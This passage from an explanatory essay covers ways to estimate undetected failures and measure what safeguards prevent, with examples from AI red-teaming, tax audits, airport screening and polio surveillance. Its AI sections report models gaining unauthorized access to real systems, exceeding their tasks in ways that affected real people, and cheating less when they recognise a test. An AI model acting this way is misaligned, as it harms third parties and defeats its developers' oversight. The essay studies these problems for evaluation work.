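The estimate is rough because the teams had only 12 failures in common. A standard formula for the margin of error puts the total between about 65 and 130, so anywhere from 7 to 72 failures could remain. The estimate also depends on which failures reviewers count as the same. If they treated three of the 12 shared failures as different because the teams had described them differently, the estimate would rise to 133. The method counts trivial and catastrophic failures equally, so a developer may want separate estimates for serious failures.

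### When both teams miss the same things

Two teams that use similar methods tend to find the same failures and miss the same ones. Their lists then overlap more than independent teams' lists would, which makes the estimate too low.

Suppose a system has 200 failures, of which 50 are easy to find and 150 are hard. Team A finds 30 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones, while team B finds 20 and 10, so their totals are again 40 and 30. Even if luck alone decides which failures each team finds within each group, we would expect both teams to find about 12 of the same easy failures and one of the same hard ones. The formula then gives about 92 failures, less than half the true number.

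The estimate can also miss a whole category of failures. If both teams test a chatbot only in English, the chatbot could have another 500 failures in other languages without changing the estimate. A developer should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum and choose teams with different methods. But the teams shouldn't divide the work between them. If they deliberately search different areas and find only three of the same failures, the formula gives a total of 400, which could be far too high.

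Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a repeated search of this kind in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 records of Claude's test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. It then found a fourth among runs with internet access that the scan had missed. It later searched about 481 million records, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

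If we treat this as two searches that found the same four incidents, capture-recapture estimates a total of four. That is reassuring, especially since the wider search covered the kind of gap that had caused the earlier omission. But the method assumes the searches were independent, and these weren't. Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it began the wider search, and it used AI agents to look through records both times, so both searches could have missed an incident that such agents tend to overlook.

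### Fixing failures between searches

Capture-recapture also fails if, before team B starts, the developer fixes the failures team A found. Suppose there are 100 failures, team A finds 40, and the developer fixes them. If team B then finds 30% of the remaining 60, it finds 18. The formula divides by the number of failures both teams found, which is zero.

Fixing only some of the known failures is in a way worse than fixing all of them, because the resulting estimate looks reasonable. If the developer fixes 20 of team A's 40 failures, team B searches a system with 80 remaining failures and finds 24, including six that team A also found. Multiplying the two teams' counts and dividing by the overlap gives 40 × 24 / 6 = 160, twice the number that remain. The developer can correct this by leaving the fixed failures off team A's list, which gives 20 × 24 / 6 = 80. This works only if the fixes didn't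 remove or create any other failures.

A simpler approach is for both teams to test the same unchanged copy while the developer fixes the public version, so that known weaknesses don't have to be left open for the sake of the estimate.

If a developer has only one team and fixes failures after each round, it can instead estimate the total from how much the number found falls between rounds. Suppose the team finds 40 failures in the first round and 24 in the second with the same effort. Finding 60% as many suggests that 60% of the failures remained after the first round, so the first 40 were 40% of a total of 100. But testers usually find the easiest failures first. If the second round finds only 10, the same reasoning gives a total of about 53 and suggests that three remain, when there could be hundreds that are harder to find.

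### Testing with the safeguards off

When a model refuses every harmful request, testers can't see whether it could have done the harm. To find out, they use safeguards-off testing, which runs a version of the model without some of its usual protections. A company can then learn that a model is dangerous even if its safeguards have prevented every incident. According to Anthropic, it is standard in cybersecurity tests to run models without the cyber safeguards of their released versions.

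The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of this kind on December 1, 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled. In earlier AISI tests, the designers had left a weak route for the models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberate way in.

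AISI asked the models to take administrative control of the company's research network and gave them no further guidance. These are the results:

| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was saturated almost as soon as it was finished. AISI had spent five months building it, and the institute's chief executive had expected it to last much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The two Astra models can still be distinguished by time and cost, but not by success rate.

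A real company might have been harder to break into. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's reservations. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was responding to attacks. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections because it worked poorly in the simulation. Unlike most organizations' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The next version will test separately what models can do from outside a network and from a foothold inside it, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026).

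Despite these limits, AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, more money or human help could improve on them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also weaker evidence than the Astra models' successes. A successful run proves that a model can do the task under those conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Similarly, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do.

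AISI's results don't show how well OpenAI's safeguards work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier cybersecurity requests. To measure their effect, testers would have to repeat the task with the safeguards on and keep trying after refusals, as a determined attacker would. The results also don't give an untreated rate, meaning how often attacks would happen without the safeguards, because that also depends on how many people would try to use the model for attacks.

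Testing a model without safeguards can itself cause harm. In an earlier AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and no cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by AISI, reports that the institute resumed most testing after it tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. The models in the Zero Energy test had no internet access.

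### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

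*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by AISI in December 2026, reports findings from its tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs in one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model always behaves well and a 50% chance that it misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test. If it never suspects tests, a misbehaving model has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting through 100 runs without a violation, so a clean result would practically rule out misbehavior. But if a misbehaving model suspects a test in 96% of runs and always behaves well in those, its chance of a clean result is 67%. A clean result would then lower the probability that the model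 misbehaves only from 50% to 40%.

A clean result therefore counts slightly in the model's favor. Treating it as proof that the model is hiding something would repeat Earl Warren's mistake about the lack of sabotage. The example also assumes the worst about how the model acts when it suspects a test. A model can consider whether it is being tested and then decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. If Mythos 5.2 wondered about tests just as often during ordinary work, its behavior in tests could still be a fair guide to its behavior elsewhere.

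Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring whether awareness affects what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company examined internal activity for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

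A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, did measure a change in behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. With the same sentence added, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Since only the sentence changed, it probably caused most of the drop for Fable 5.2. But the sentence may also have suggested that cheating was unwelcome, and the post calls its findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

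Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had affected real people. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

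A model that recognizes a test could fail on purpose, but it couldn't have broken into AISI's network without the skill to do so. Evaluation awareness therefore casts little doubt on the Astra models' successes. It matters much more when a newer model misbehaves less in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If training is responsible, the improvement should also appear in ordinary use, but models that behave well only because they suspect a test could still misbehave there.

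## Ways to keep measuring a behavior while blocking it

Red-teaming shows how well a safeguard stands up to testers, but not how often people would misbehave without it. To find that out, or to check that a quiet record doesn't come from broken detection, the people who run a safeguard have to build measurement into its everyday use. They have several ways to do this, which answer different questions:

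| Method | What people do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Exempt randomly chosen cases from the safeguard | The untreated rate, among people who still try |
| Shadow mode | Have a rule record what it would have blocked, without blocking it | What a new or suspended rule would do |
| Random audit | Inspect randomly chosen cases closely | What targeted checks miss |
| Seeded test | Insert artificial violations | Whether detection still works |

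### The price of a holdout

Manapat's holdout was a random 5% of risky payments, which were exempted from blocking. A holdout allows whatever harm the exempted cases do, and a short calculation gives the minimum a shop would have to pay just to learn whether a danger still exists.

Suppose each exempted case has a probability *p* of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that *n* cases cause no harm at all is

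$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm, the chance of seeing none has to be 5%. That happens when *pn* is about 3, so the trial needs about 3/*p* cases. That is about 30 emails if one suspicious email in ten is spam, and about three million cases if one case in a million does harm. The average number of harms in *n* cases is *pn*, so a trial that runs to its end lets through about three harms on average, whatever *p* is.

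Stopping a trial at the first harm limits the loss to one case if people see each outcome before they exempt the next case. A shop that exempted ten payments a day would finish a 30-payment trial in three days, weeks before the first chargeback arrived. To benefit from stopping early, it would have to exempt one payment at a time and wait two months for each outcome, so the trial could take five years.

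One harm also gives little information about how large the danger is. If the first fraud occurs on the twelfth payment, the fraud rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 28%. When harms are rare, estimating their rate to within about 20% requires observing roughly 100 of them.

The same arithmetic limits what a trial with no incidents can prove. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that after *n* operations without a particular complication, its risk could still be as high as 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. For example, after 300 such operations, a surgeon can't rule out a 1% risk.

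Briefly turning off a spam filter is a reasonable way to learn whether it is still needed, because the only harm is a few extra spam emails. The same test is unacceptable for a reactor safeguard, because even one meltdown is too many. Making the trial smaller doesn't help, because a trial too small to risk a meltdown is also too small to reveal the danger.

For catastrophes, people have to use less direct evidence. They can count attempts and near misses, use records from before the safeguard, or test each part of the safeguard separately. AI developers can test a system in simulation with its safeguards off. None of these methods measures the untreated rate, so someone has to combine the results into an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends doing this openly, by putting all the available information into the starting probabilities of a Bayesian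 calculation. It warns that using the 3/*n* limit as if it were the risk, out of caution, can backfire when the figure is used in later decisions. For example, a hospital with only 30 operations of some kind on record would have to plan for a 10% risk of every disaster that had never happened there.

### How many patients should go without a score

Liley and colleagues suggested a holdout as one way to update a medical risk score without learning from patients whom the old score had already helped. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) worked out how large the holdout should be. Their example is a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers that risk but has slight risks itself, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. Women in the holdout would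 get no score, and doctors would treat them as well as they could without one.

A small holdout produces an inaccurate new score, while a large one leaves many patients without any score. If *N* is the total number of patients, *n* the number in the holdout, *k*₁ the average cost for a patient without a score and *k*₂(*n*) the average cost for a patient whose score came from *n* holdout patients, the total cost is

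$$\ell(n)=k_1n+k_2(n)(N-n)$$

Suppose there are 100,000 patients (all figures here are invented). Without a score, 5% have a complication. A perfect score would reduce that rate to 4%, and a score trained on *n* patients would reduce it to 4% plus 5/*n*.

| Holdout size | Complications in the holdout | Complications among the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 4,455 | 4,505 |
| 7,000 | 350 | 3,786 | 4,136 |
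| 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,220 | 4,220 |

The best holdout size here is about 7,000 patients, or 7%. With ten times as many patients, it would be about 22,000, or only 2%, because the best size grows with the square root of *N*. Large health systems can therefore run a holdout with a much smaller share of their patients.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compared using a holdout with keeping the old score or retraining on everyone. They measured excess harm, meaning harm beyond what would occur with a perfect score. With either alternative, excess harm grows at least in proportion to the number of patients. With a holdout and more frequent updates, a thousand times as many patients can lead to only about a hundred times as much excess harm. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually, that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes, and that the alternatives stay somewhat wrong however much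 data they use. A hospital that already knew from a randomized trial how well the treatment worked might be able to correct its records well enough to do without a holdout.

Untreated patients can't serve as a holdout, since most of them had low scores. Doctors can also spoil a real holdout if they learn what the score is based on and use that knowledge to judge patients who have no score. Assigning different doctors to the two groups would help.

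### Consent and exploitation

Critics can object that a holdout experiments on people who haven't agreed to it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to use one can be worse, because everyone then receives a less accurate score. This is a good argument about total harm, but patients in the holdout bear a risk mainly for the benefit of later patients. Asking for consent respects their choice, although people who agree may differ from those who don't. The paper accepts that if every patient must have a score, the hospital will have to use a less accurate one. It considers holdouts easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care usually works and a mistake does little harm.

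Consent is even harder to get when the harm falls on someone else. If a court released a random sample of high-risk defendants, the defendants would benefit, but their possible victims would not have agreed to the risk. A shop that lets through a sample of suspicious card payments can at least refund the cardholders.

Attackers can also exploit an exemption. If a shop exempts 5% of risky payments at random, a thief who tries the same card 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one payment through. The shop can prevent this by exempting random cards instead of random payments, so that a refused card stays refused. A gang with 100 stolen cards could still use about five of them, so the shop should also cap the amount it exempts.

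### Shadow mode

A rule in shadow mode runs on real cases and records which ones it would have blocked, but lets them all proceed. Suppose a shop runs a new fraud rule this way for a month. The rule matches 500 payments, and 150 of them later lead to chargebacks. The shop learns that the rule would have stopped 150 frauds and turned away about 350 apparently honest customers. It would not have learned either number if it had blocked those payments from the start.

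Running a new rule in shadow mode only delays a kind of protection the shop didn't have before. Putting an existing rule into shadow mode does much more harm, because everything it used to block now gets through, in effect making every case a holdout. The shop still keeps the rule's log, so it can see whether suspicious payments are increasing before the chargebacks arrive.

Shadow mode is least informative when the shop wants to loosen a rule that is still blocking payments, because the payments a looser version would allow have no outcomes yet. Outcomes are also missing when another safeguard stops a case that the shadow rule has matched.

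A trial in shadow mode also can't show how people will respond to being blocked. Thieves have no reason to change their methods while a rule blocks nothing, so a rule that looks excellent in the trial may catch much less once it takes effect and they adapt. It may also prevent fraud that it never records, by driving thieves away.

### Random tax audits in the United States

Tax agencies mostly audit returns that look suspicious. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) learned only from those audits, it would have the same problem as police who learn about crime only where they patrol. The correction for patrol data can't help with returns that nobody ever audits.

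The IRS therefore also audits returns at random. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Closing the gap* (2007), the agency began these audits in 1964, usually ran them every three years, and ended the original program after a study of 1988 returns. Bennett, in *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study*, writes that many people considered the audits too burdensome for taxpayers and the agency. The IRS tried three times in the 1990s to run another study, but failed to win support from Congress and others.

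The IRS used the random audits to build its formulas for choosing which ordinary returns to audit. From 1993 until 2006, those formulas were based on 1988 returns. By 2002, the IRS feared that it had become worse at finding cheats and was auditing honest people unnecessarily, according to *Tax Administration* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

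A new program examined about 46,000 returns for 2001. As far as examiners could tell, people had reported 92.4% of the tax they owed, compared with 93.2% in 1988. The unreported tax that examiners detected had risen from $32.3 billion to $80.3 billion, but mostly because the total tax owed had more than doubled. Compliance had barely changed between 1988 and 2001, but the IRS couldn't have known this without measuring it. Earlier rates had ranged from 91.6% to 93.2%, so even the small decline may not have been unusual.

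These audits measure cheating under current enforcement. They don't show how much people would cheat without it, because people who expect an audit may report more honestly, and employers also tell the IRS what they paid. Examiners also miss some underreporting. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that adjusting for this raises the IRS's estimate of tax lost each year to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion. Almost half the higher estimate is thus a statistical correction, and the IRS had not studied why its examiners missed so much. In a trial on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different possible problems than the regular examiners did.

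The IRS has continued to shrink the program because of its cost. The yearly sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 for 2006–2015, and the agency expects to use about 4,000 from now on. All else equal, that cut from the 2001 size makes the margin of error more than three times as wide. The IRS is trying to compensate by using AI to choose more informative returns. But The Washington Times (2026) reported that in early 2025 the IRS research and analytics unit, which produces these estimates, lost 63 employees who worked on AI.

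### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports use seeded tests to check their baggage screeners. *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Route Fifty, 2000) described the system when American airports were about to adopt it. A computer inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. When a screener reports a weapon, the computer immediately shows whether it was an inserted image. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the image. The inserted weapons also make targets less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect.

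Seeded tests put nobody in danger, so airports can run many of them. If screeners caught all of 300 fake guns, their true miss rate for guns like those would probably be below 1%. A holdout could provide similar evidence about real weapons only by letting them onto planes. However, even a perfect score on seeded tests wouldn't show whether anyone still tries to bring a gun.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport, where the computer aimed to put a false item in 2.9% of bags. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items to the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items, and those who did better with the false images also did better in the covert tests. For a typical screener, a false-image score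 one standard deviation higher corresponded to finding about 85% of the real items instead of 79%. The false-image scores are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to performance.

The tests became less informative over the four years. At first, about 93 images were enough to separate stronger screeners from weaker ones reasonably well, but by the end it took 189, because scores had risen so far that the screeners differed little. The airport was replacing as few as 10% of the images each year, so Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognize the images.

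Screeners can also spot a false weapon because it looks wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from one airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% when the computer put the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8% when it put the weapon in a bag. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, which gives screeners a reason to look for such flaws instead of weapons. Using mostly bags and replacing familiar images would help, and covert tests with real objects can show whether the scores still reflect how well screeners detect real weapons.

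### Counting paralysis that isn't polio

Polio surveillance relies on something like a naturally occurring seeded test. Polio can suddenly leave a child's limb weak and limp, but so can other infections, toxins and diseases. According to *Profile of polio-compatible cases in Nigeria, 2006–2016*, a health system should find at least one such case per 100,000 children under 15 each year even if the country has no polio, and at least two if polio is still spreading there. A country that reports no polio and almost no other paralysis probably isn't looking hard enough. Greece, polio-free since 2002, still keeps this count.

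Laboratories also need good samples to tell polio from other causes of paralysis. The target is for 80% of patients to provide two stool samples, taken at least a day apart and within 14 days of becoming paralyzed, that reach the laboratory in good condition. *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* (Whitmire, Wadood and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 of 28 high-risk countries met both targets in 2024, up from 21 the year before. Only 15 countries met both targets in at least 80% of their regions.

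These targets can reveal when surveillance weakens. *Ethiopia towards polio eradication* notes that testing of paralysis cases fell by 34% worldwide in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Without a count of paralysis cases unrelated to polio, a fall in polio reports that year could have looked like progress.

But a good national average for disease surveillance can hide places that nobody is monitoring. The World Health Organization removed Nigeria from its list of polio-endemic countries in 2015, after the country had recorded no wild polio since July 2014. In August and September 2016, health workers reported four cases in Borno, a state with an armed insurgency. Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017) explain in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* that the closest known relative of these viruses was last detected in 2013, so polio had been spreading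 unnoticed. Health workers had been unable to reach about half the state's settlements. Yet Borno reported 27 cases of paralysis not caused by polio per 100,000 children in 2016, nine times its surveillance target, according to an earlier report on Nigeria also titled *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*.

Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, used Nigeria's surveillance records to estimate the probability that the virus was gone. They first estimated the chance that each step in detecting an infection would succeed. Only about 1 infection in 200 causes paralysis. If health workers learn of 90% of the paralysed patients and get good samples from 90% of those, and the laboratory detects the virus in 97% of the samples, the system finds about 1 infection in 255. Sewage tests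 can find some of the others. The model combines both sources for each district and month, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the virus is gone.

After 23 months without a detection, the model gave an 85% probability that Nigeria was free of wild polio. The virus was still there, but the model had given that a 15% chance, which isn't negligible. By the time Africa was declared free of wild polio in 2020, the model's estimate was 98%. Two outcomes in one country are too few to show that the model's probabilities are accurate.

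### Written reasons and review dates

Measurements are more useful if people know what decision they were meant to inform. When someone creates a rule, they can write down what harm prompted it, how often that harm occurred beforehand, which other safeguards protect against it, and what evidence would justify removing the rule. A later manager then has an estimate of how often the harm would occur without the rule.

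A review date makes someone look at rules that cause no trouble, such as the forgotten exclusions in Sigma's detection rules. But a reviewer who checks only recent violations will repeat the shop manager's mistake at each review. The written reasons should therefore specify what the reviewer must check, such as a fresh seeded test or a holdout.

The IRS skipped part of this when it changed how it chose returns for random audits. For 2019 returns, it sensibly picked 4,000 using the old method and 4,000 using the new one. It then dropped the old method before the results were complete, though it could still bring it back. GAO found that the agency had not recorded which design options it chose and why, or set targets for judging the new method. Officials said they wanted to be able to consider unforeseen information. That is reasonable, but without targets, almost any result could seem good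 enough.

### Relaxing a rule in stages

Someone who wants to remove a rule can relax it gradually and decide in advance what would make them restore it. Suppose a shop's filter blocks 10,000 payments each month. The shop releases a random 100 of them, waits two months for chargebacks, and restores the full rule if five or more were fraudulent. If the true fraud rate is 1%, the shop has about a 1 in 300 chance of restoring the rule by mistake. If the rate is 10%, it has about a 1 in 40 chance of continuing to relax the rule by mistake. If the shop continues, it releases 1,000 payments, and later all of them.

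The later stages matter because thieves who have given up on the shop may not return until about half of these payments get through. An organization with many branches can test this earlier by lifting the rule completely in a few of them, chosen at random. In either case, the trigger should depend on the earliest sign, such as a rise in suspicious attempts, because chargebacks arrive too late to prevent much of the loss.

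A trigger also helps only if restoring the rule stops the harm. Oral polio vaccine contains weakened live viruses, which can spread where few people are vaccinated and eventually regain the ability to paralyze. In 2016, after wild type 2 polio had been eradicated, countries removed the type 2 virus from the routine oral vaccine. They added at least one dose of an injected vaccine that covers all three types, and health agencies kept a type 2 oral vaccine in reserve for outbreaks.

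Surveillance detected outbreaks, and health workers brought the type 2 vaccine back, giving about 517 million doses of a newer version in 31 countries in 2024 alone. Even so, vaccine-derived viruses, mostly type 2, paralyzed 464 people that year. These figures don't prove that removing type 2 from the routine vaccine was a mistake, because keeping it would have kept releasing the virus that causes these outbreaks. But a shop can switch its filter back on in a minute, while a vaccine campaign has to reach every unprotected child, including those in places health workers can't safely enter.
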